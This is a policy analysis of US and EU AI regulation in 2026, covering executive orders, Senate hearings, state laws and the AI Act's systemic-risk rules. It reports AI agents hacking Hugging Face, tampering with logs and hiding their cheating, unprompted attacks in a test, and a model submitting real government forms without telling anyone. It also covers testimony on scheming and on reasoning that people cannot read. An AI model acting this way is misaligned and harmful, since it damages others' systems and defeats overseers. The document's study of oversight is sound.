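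The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took them off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic on security before the models came back. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The general launch followed on 9 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that no developer could regard the scheme as voluntary after this. The centre is a liberal think tank and a steady critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its account of events also matches the one in Forlini's *'Baffling': White House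 won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unpublished but not classified. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

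The public knows about the framework from people who attended. Axios reported that it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. The framework excludes open models, although The Daily Signal reported that officials were thinking of including them. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

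"National security risks" is a broader phrase than the June order's "cyber capabilities". It could cover biological weapons and, read generously, even a model that resists supervision. But Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests themselves as assessments of offensive hacking ability.

In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, such as which models it covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

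### A model that is bad at hacking and hard to supervise

Suppose a developer builds a large model that is poor at hacking but good at misleading the people who check its work. The two presidents' orders treat it very differently.

Under Biden's order, the model would fit the definition of a dual-use model because that definition mentions evading human control. But however deceptive the model was, its developer would have to report it to the Commerce Department, and say how it was protected, only if training took more than 10^26 operations. If the developer did report it, officials might learn little from its red-team results, because deception was not on the interim list of subjects. They would still know that the model existed, and the AI Safety Institute could then have asked to test its autonomy.

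The model would do badly on the NSA's benchmark, so it would not be a covered frontier model under Trump's order and would not face a 30-day review. Officials could still try to apply the order to it by interpreting "national security risks" broadly, and CAISI might examine it if the developer had an agreement. The requirement that systems be "controllable" would apply if an intelligence agency wanted to use the model.

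| Model | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor hacker, hard to supervise, training above 10^26 operations | Developer must report | No review under the cyber benchmark |
| Poor hacker, hard to supervise, training below 10^26 operations | Fits the definition, but no report under the interim rule | No review under the cyber benchmark |
| Expert hacker, easy to supervise, training below 10^26 operations | Fits the definition, but no report under the interim rule | Covered, with up to 30 days' access if the developer agrees |

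Testing for a dangerous skill, as the newer approach does, would find it in a small model that a compute threshold misses. This is an advantage because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computation.

An AI system that escaped its operators would probably have to defeat some computer security on the way, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, so a hacking benchmark should flag many of the systems that could escape. But the benchmark measures only what a model can do, not what it will do unprompted. For example, American officials held back Mythos 5 in June because of its abilities, a month before it carried out unprompted attacks in the British institute's test. The American tests are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had looked for such behaviour.

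Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models for review as close to public release as possible. A review that starts a month before launch would come too late to prevent an accident during a company's own testing, like the Hugging Face break-in. Biden's reporting rule, by contrast, covered training that was under way or planned.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

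Trump's order opens with the claim that America leads in AI partly because it refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On that view, a short, voluntary review burdens the companies little and keeps them cooperating. There is also a good argument for concentrating on hacking, although it does not appear in the order. Mythos had shown that the danger was real, the NSA already employed people who could measure it, and work on repairing software could begin at once. None of this was true of deception by AI systems, which researchers still struggle to measure.

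Anthropic's preview of Mythos only partly explains this narrower focus, since Lutnick had left autonomy off CAISI's list ten months earlier. The Congressional Research Service sees the 2026 order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making systems reflect human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

Secrecy is harder to defend. Publishing the hacking tests might help foreign spies or let developers train their models to score just under the threshold, but neither risk is a reason to hide who qualifies as a trusted partner. The White House gave no explanation when asked, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies told Semafor's reporters that firms outside the meeting might stay away from a scheme they knew too little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expected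 something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology.

The Federation of American Scientists made a more technical criticism in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a company deserves early access to the most powerful models.

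Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's paper, proposed that the Pentagon bring in independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and experience with the agencies involved, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepted that another layer of assessment would take time and money, and left the final decision with the agencies.

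Both changes would make the hacking test more trustworthy, but it would still test only hacking. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, includes a suggestion that would do more to address models that are hard to supervise. Officials could keep their benchmarks secret and add a public screen, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers know whether the government wants to see their model. A screen based on computing power would work much as Biden's threshold did, bringing a large model to the government's attention even if the model could not hack.

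## Congress and the US states: from testimony to bills and laws

A president can revoke an executive order, so a lasting American rule on AI has to come from Congress or a state legislature. Congress has mostly held hearings. At three of them, two in 2023 and one in September 2026, senators asked researchers and company heads what could go wrong. The witnesses' emphasis moved from false information and fraud towards AI that nobody can stop. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took part in all three hearings. Meanwhile, California and New York passed AI laws.

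### May 2023: Altman's worst fear

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law met on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Blumenthal, its chair, opened by playing a recording of a software clone of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written.

Sam Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), dealt with privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and the model refused more than 99% of requests for forbidden content. Altman conceded that the company could not anticipate every "potential abuse, or failure of the technology", a phrase that covers both misuse and accident. He touched on loss of control only indirectly, by mentioning that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested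 GPT-4's ability to carry out "certain autonomous actions". The team that ran those tests later became METR, whose president testified in 2026.

The questions made it even less clear which danger was under discussion. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. He said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world" only after Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of the industry, pointed out that he had not answered, and he still didn't say how the harm would come about.

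Marcus mainly feared unreliable systems in the hands of irresponsible companies. One chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Altman went further than either by proposing an agency that would license the most capable models and test, among other things, whether a model could copy itself and escape.

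Sen. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies it regulated, and asked why Congress should not let people who were harmed sue. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), had election integrity and company liability in its title. In 2026 he proposed a similar right to sue over AI agents that hack.

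### July 2023: misuse first, control as practice for later

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2016 paper on accidents, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the dangers by date. He wrote that current systems already raised problems of privacy, bias and propaganda. Within two or three years, AI might help many more people cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. Later, as systems became more autonomous, they might be hard to control and, at the extreme, could threaten humanity.

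He extrapolated the dates from three trends. Companies were using two to five times as many chips each year to train models, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying his figures gives growth of roughly six to twenty times a year.

Anthropic had also spent six months with biosecurity experts studying steps in making a biological weapon that nobody can learn from Google or textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but only "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected later models to fill in the rest unless developers added safeguards. The forecast held up fairly well, since by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help.

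Amodei thought loss of control was a real possibility but too abstract and distant for lawmakers to address directly. He suggested starting with nearer dangers, which would "serve as practice". Developers would have to pass safety tests during training and before release. These would first cover weapons and hacking, and the same tests could later measure whether a system was able to escape control. He warned that such standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary.

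This was a clever way to get a remote danger onto the agenda, but it works only if officials later widen the tests. The Trump administration's voluntary 2026 review shows the weakness, because it measures little besides hacking ability.

The other two witnesses that day were less patient. Yoshua Bengio, who now chairs the International AI Safety Report, warned about AI systems that escape human control. He wanted regulation at home and abroad, and research on defending society against "rogue" systems. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, asked for "a kill switch" that must be used if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did three years later. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists all three witnesses, and the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised their substantive discussion of existential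 risk.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that combined the licensing Altman had proposed with the lawsuits Hawley had proposed. An independent body would license advanced general-purpose models, and people harmed by AI could sue. The outline contained no kill switch, and Congress did not turn it into law.

### September 2026: "Rogue AI"

When Hawley held his own hearing on 30 September 2026, as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee, senators already had a real case in the Hugging Face break-in. He listed other recent cyberattacks on government agencies. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley said he wasn't sure AI would cause human extinction, but was deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents.

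Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, stressed the danger of scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing other goals. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), he compares a scheming model to a disloyal employee who appears to help. He also notes that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. A scheming model would therefore have more chances to hide what it is doing. Hobbhahn asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout development.

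He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that models produce while they work, because people can read it for signs of deception. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and they had no reliable way to monitor it. They could train another model to translate, he said, but that seemed "very brittle".

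Kokotajlo also expected misbehaviour to become harder to detect, partly because models are becoming skilled enough at hacking to hide what they have done. He put the chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He wanted outsiders to see companies' incident logs. METR had been able to investigate only one of several episodes at OpenAI, with six days on site, and Kokotajlo compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

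Kokotajlo also wanted the government to push OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power spent on AI research and development to about 10%. Recent estimates put it at about half for each company. The cut would address the supposed source of loss of control by slowing the automation of research, and it would leave more computing power for customers and safety work. It would also be a very large intervention in private business, based on a forecast that its own author gives even odds.

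Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, brought the hearing back to misuse. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on machinery rather than really inventing new ones. This largely matched the predictions in the 2018 misuse report. Many small utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks, and he asked for better information-sharing laws and one clear federal contact during an attack.

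| Hearing | Witness | Danger stressed | Remedy requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | Harmful content, false answers, disinformation | Licensing agency, safety tests, outside audits |
| May 2023 | Marcus, New York University | Unreliable systems, irresponsible companies | Review before release, a new agency |
| May 2023 | Montgomery, IBM | Harm from high-risk uses | Rules for particular uses |
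| July 2023 | Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, chiefly of biology | Mandatory tests, protection of chips and models from theft |
| July 2023 | Bengio, Mila | Loss of control | National and international rules, research on defences |
| July 2023 | Russell, Berkeley | Loss of control | Kill switch, recall of systems that break rules |
| September 2026 | Painter, METR | Agents that cheat, coordinate and conceal | Public disclosure of capabilities and incidents |
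| September 2026 | Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Scheming | Embedded evaluators, monitoring, readable reasoning |
| September 2026 | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Loss of control through automated research | Transparency, less computing power for AI research |
| September 2026 | Ohm, Georgetown University | Gaps in hacking and liability law | Strict liability for serious harm, a right to sue |
| September 2026 | Gaudette, Dragos | Faster and easier attacks on infrastructure | Information sharing, a clear federal contact |

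The dates partly explain the change, because by 2026 the witnesses had a real incident to discuss. The choice of witnesses also contributed, since a panel with different expertise would have told Hawley less about scheming. In 2023 two of the six witnesses ran AI companies, and a third worked for IBM. In 2026 none of the five ran an AI company, since Altman had declined, and three ran organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI.

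### Would slowing down help China?

Senators responded to Kokotajlo's proposal for less research with the usual objection that China might not do the same. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States would lose ground if it limited its companies and China did not limit its own. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted better safeguards but no pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

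Gallego questioned the premise, asking why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would "all of a sudden" let rogue AI agents loose in its tightly controlled economy and society. It is a good question, and Liu doesn't record an answer. But the Chinese government wanting to control agents doesn't mean its engineers can. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, presumably against the company's wishes.

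The two sides were partly talking about different things. Ernst was worried about which country would have the best AI, while Gallego was talking about whether China would tolerate AI that disobeys. Beijing could restrict agents heavily inside China and still race to build stronger models. Senators could also believe both that an uncontrolled system would be a disaster for everyone and that falling behind would be a disaster for their country, a trap that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in their 2019 work on structural risk.

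LaCasse reports that Kokotajlo thought limits on American research could also slow China's progress. This is plausible if Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods, but much less so if they could keep advancing on their own. How far a pause would set the United States back relative to China depends on the same question, which the hearing did little to settle. The United States would not necessarily have to act alone, either. Six days before the hearing, Trump and Xi had met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety.

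### "AI agent" or "employee"

Paul Ohm asked senators to imagine the reports on what happened at OpenAI in July and August with the words "AI agent" replaced by "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment", including a confession.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why nobody could bring that indictment. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who enters a computer without permission. A prosecutor must show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson that he would not look to current law for such cases.

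Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed. Kajunju argued that only the company that had the first incident could say it did not know its models might do this, and that after several such incidents it would be hard to describe another as unknowing. This argument supports blaming a company more than it shows that the company's conduct fits the wording of the statute. A company that knows its agents sometimes break into computers, and still runs them with weak containment, has probably been reckless, but it may not know about a particular break-in while it is happening.

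A civil case may get further than a criminal one. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, according to Liu. It is seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Ohm thought negligence, product liability and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair or deceptive practices might also apply. He wanted Congress to let victims sue under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack.

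Hawley announced his own bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Roll Call reports that it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also state that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, or to users who send out an agent to commit crimes. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described the bill as already introduced, but LaCasse, writing a day later, still referred to plans to introduce it.

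The bill treats an AI agent as a product whose maker is liable for it, and Hawley gave the examples of a hospital emergency room that crashes and a bank that shuts down. Liability falls under the accident category, but it could also reduce the risk of losing control if it led companies to build stronger test environments.

### California: catastrophic risk defined

States had already begun to legislate on these dangers. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which left out the shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it,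 and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold that Biden had used for reporting. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

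- given "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped supervision, which the law words as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

So evasion of control is explicitly included. The clause about murder and theft uses the same test as Ohm's thought experiment, which is whether the act would be a crime if a person did it. Legislators could therefore describe a machine's behaviour without deciding whether a machine can intend anything.

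The definition almost entirely omits accidents. If a hospital network relied on a powerful model that miscalculated doses and 60 patients died, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition, although they exceed its threshold. Nobody would have built a weapon, the model would not have evaded control, and a person who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product law.

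Most of the duties concern disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The plan must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and protect employees who raise concerns. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers do not need state approval to release a model.

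The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack that no person supervised, but it was not a catastrophe in the legal sense because it hurt nobody physically and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might still have had to report it. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents had tampered with logs and disguised their cheating, and their test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. A lawyer could therefore make a good case that the duty applied, and the main dispute would be whether the increase in risk was material.

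SB 53 would probably not require a report of a less dramatic incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, because it involved no injury and no evident deception. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way across May and August. The department processed none of them. Engineers would certainly still want to know about a system that moves from a practice form to a real one without telling anyone.

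### New York: faster reports

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original text set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which describes the Hugging Face agents better than anything in the Californian law does.

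Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes an AI model evading control. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, far sooner than in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

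The narrowing made it easier for companies to follow one set of rules in two large states, but it also left both laws aimed at a handful of firms. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) responded to New York's rules by calling for broader, independent incident reporting. They cite a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto that showed AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm. The worm changed its strategy as it spread between devices.

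A frontier law would barely apply to a worm like that, because the model might be too small to meet the threshold and its developer might know nothing about the attack. Matias and Zhang also note that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, half of them designed to work in unconstrained environments. When one of these tools fails, the first person to notice will probably be a customer or a stranger whose computer it reached, and neither has any duty to report it.

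### Shutdown, testing and lawsuits in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded to the break-in by proposing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. TechRadar quoted Lieu as saying that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". In an article, Lieu's office complained that the agents had roamed the internet unchecked for four days, and added that the same acts would be a felony for a human.

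The act described in Stan (2026), *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow down, suspend or shut off a model. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm". Companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records that investigators need.

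This is the clearest loss-of-control remedy in any of the American texts, and it is close to what Russell had requested three years earlier. It also covers more than loss of control. Because it is triggered by what a system could do, the secretary might use it against an obedient model that would help terrorists. Stan points out that the power would belong to the Trump administration, which had already used export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market. Companies may reasonably worry about officials who dislike them having this power.

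A shutdown switch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the company did not know in time what its agents were doing. The duty to keep records might have helped more. A shutdown order also works only on copies the developer controls. If a system copied itself to other people's computers, one of the dangers ministers named at the Seoul summit, the authorities would have to find those copies first.

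Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a different kind of bill in 2025, which would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Roll Call lists loss of control among these incidents, alongside weaponisation by a foreign adversary and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labour markets. The list covers almost every danger, which helped to attract supporters from both parties. But it would leave the department, whose laboratories know most about weapons, to decide what to test first.

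Other proposals rely on the courts. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft national AI law in March 2026 that would give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. On 7 October a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day Senator Maria Cantwell, who had already called for government testing, presented a framework on "catastrophic" risks.

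That word recurs in California, in the Kill Switch Act and in Cantwell's framework. It describes how much damage a danger could do without specifying the cause, so a senator worried about terrorists and one worried about runaway systems can both vote for a bill that uses it, though their disagreement returns when someone has to write the tests.

| Measure | Main label | Safeguard | Stage reached |
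|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Misuse and loss of control | Published plans, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Misuse and loss of control | Published plans, faster incident reports, oversight office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Several, including loss of control | Tests by the Department of Energy | Introduced in 2025 |
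| Blackburn's national AI law | Mainly accident | Duty of care | Draft published in March 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | Shutdown capability and orders | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Accident, with misuse by users | Civil and criminal liability | Announced in autumn 2026 |
| House Democrat's draft | Mainly accident | Easier lawsuits against developers | Draft published in October 2026 |

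Nothing in the table's federal rows has become law. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026), published on 13 November, still describes incident reporting as something that Congress "could plausibly" introduce. Thallam attributes the failures to faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and argues that companies could have prevented the failures by following cybersecurity standards that are years old.

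Thallam is right that the walls were plainly inadequate, but that does not explain why agents tried to get through them, or why some hid what they had done. People who accept Thallam's account and people who accept Hobbhahn's can still both support incident reports, the former to find bad test environments and the latter to find scheming models. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican mainly concerned with fraud and harm to children, also asked the September witnesses about reporting.

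The White House has also moved toward incident reporting, without a statute. Hoefer reports that its new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The force then assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

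### Pre-emption and the new Congress

The Constitution lets Congress override these state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

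In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told officials to consider withholding some broadband money from states with laws they thought too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so SB 53 stayed in force. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state rules.

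The effect of pre-emption on these dangers would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress replaced them with a federal duty to test and report, companies would follow one rule and people in the other 48 states would gain protection. If it replaced them with voluntary commitments, the country would lose its only statutes that name evasion of control and have nothing binding in their place. The promises companies made at the White House on 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding", are voluntary. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat at the September hearing, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough and warned against "empty declarations".

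Hawley also opposes the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding. He told the hearing that AI executives wanted the exemption as part of a national AI law, and he saw it as a request to write their own rules. The companies would need some legal protection to agree among themselves to slow down, as Kokotajlo and several of their own leaders have suggested.

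No single committee in Congress is responsible for AI dangers. Liability belongs to the Judiciary Committee, cyberattacks to Homeland Security, and technical standards to Commerce, so how a senator labels a danger helps determine which committee handles the bill. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published by the Center for American Progress in November, argues that the danger from automated AI research is too urgent for the usual process and proposes a single committee with members from both chambers. If Congress created it, this committee could consider shutdown powers, tests and liability together.

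Any bill that the current Congress has not passed, including the Kill Switch Act, will lapse when the Congress elected on 3 November meets in January 2027. The Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. New York's law takes effect the same month.

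## The European Union: from faulty products to systemic risk

The European Union has a binding AI law for all its members, which the US Congress has so far failed to pass. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the Union's 27 countries. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a law about faulty and unfair products. By August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for the most capable models, those rules covered weapons, hacking and loss of control. By then, lawmakers had postponed most of the duties that concern faulty products.

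### Why Brussels began with accidents

The Commission's papers of 2018 and 2020 had already treated AI mainly as a matter of product safety. One reason was that the Union has wide powers over goods sold across its single market, but its treaties leave national security to member governments. Another was that the Commission had an existing method for checking products. The manufacturer of a lift or a toy checks it against legal requirements, usually by following technical standards, and then puts a CE mark on it. Lawyers call this check a conformity assessment, and for some dangerous products an independent body carries it out.

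The Commission applied the method to AI by sorting systems according to their use:

- **Banned:** a few practices, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their behaviour and then treating some of them worse.
- **High-risk:** AI in products that safety law already covered, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive tasks such as hiring, marking exams, deciding on loans and controlling borders.
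- **Limited risk:** chatbots and deepfakes, whose makers or users would have to tell people that they were dealing with AI.
- **Minimal risk:** everything else, such as spam filters, with no new duties.

Makers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements like those in the 2020 White Paper, such as using suitable training data, and pass a conformity assessment before selling the systems. This works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker knows what it is for and can check whether it unfairly marks down women, then correct it before an employer buys it.

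### A model with no fixed use

The system depended on each maker declaring an "intended purpose" for its product. A general-purpose model has no such purpose. Its developer trains it on a huge amount of text, and other companies turn it into a tutor, a legal assistant or a program that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, the company selling the hiring program would have been responsible for training data it had never seen, while the model's developer, who could have fixed the data, might have had no duties. No one would have had to check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, because that use was not on the list.

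The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, began asking lawmakers in 2021 to close this gap. In April 2023 Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and other researchers made a similar request, but mainly because they were worried about bias and about companies passing responsibility to their customers.

The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed its position in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk tasks. The European Parliament adopted a position that went further in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. It would have required developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

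In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for these models. They preferred codes of conduct that developers would write themselves, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. But the three governments also argued on principle that the law should regulate uses of AI, because the danger lies in how people use it. IBM's Christina Montgomery had made the same argument to American senators that May.

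That is a reasonable view of accidents, since a mistake by a hiring program does harm only where an employer relies on it. It is much weaker for the dangers that governments had just discussed at Bletchley Park, because a model that can plan a cyberattack or deceive its testers has that ability before anyone turns it into a product.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Developers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The compromise included the codes the three governments wanted, but as a way to comply with a binding law that carries fines.

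### The legal meaning of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the Union's market, because the model is widely used or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread through the many businesses that build on the model.

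The AI Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't specify a cause, so it can cover risks from a terrorist, a defect or a model that resists its operators. The causes appear in Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, which mentions "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration, issued five weeks before negotiators reached their compromise on the Act. In the Act, the phrase helps to interpret enforceable duties.

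To make the rule workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk. The threshold is a tenth of the one that Biden and California chose. It is a hundred times the 10^23 operations at which the Commission treats a language model as general-purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

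Computing power is a poor long-term guide to systemic risk, because a training run that counts as very large today will soon be ordinary. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice assumed that the duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or take models' abilities into account.

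For loss of control, however, a threshold based on size has an advantage over the American hacking test. A large model that is poor at hacking but misleads its supervisors would meet the EU threshold, so its developer would have to examine the risk of losing control of it.

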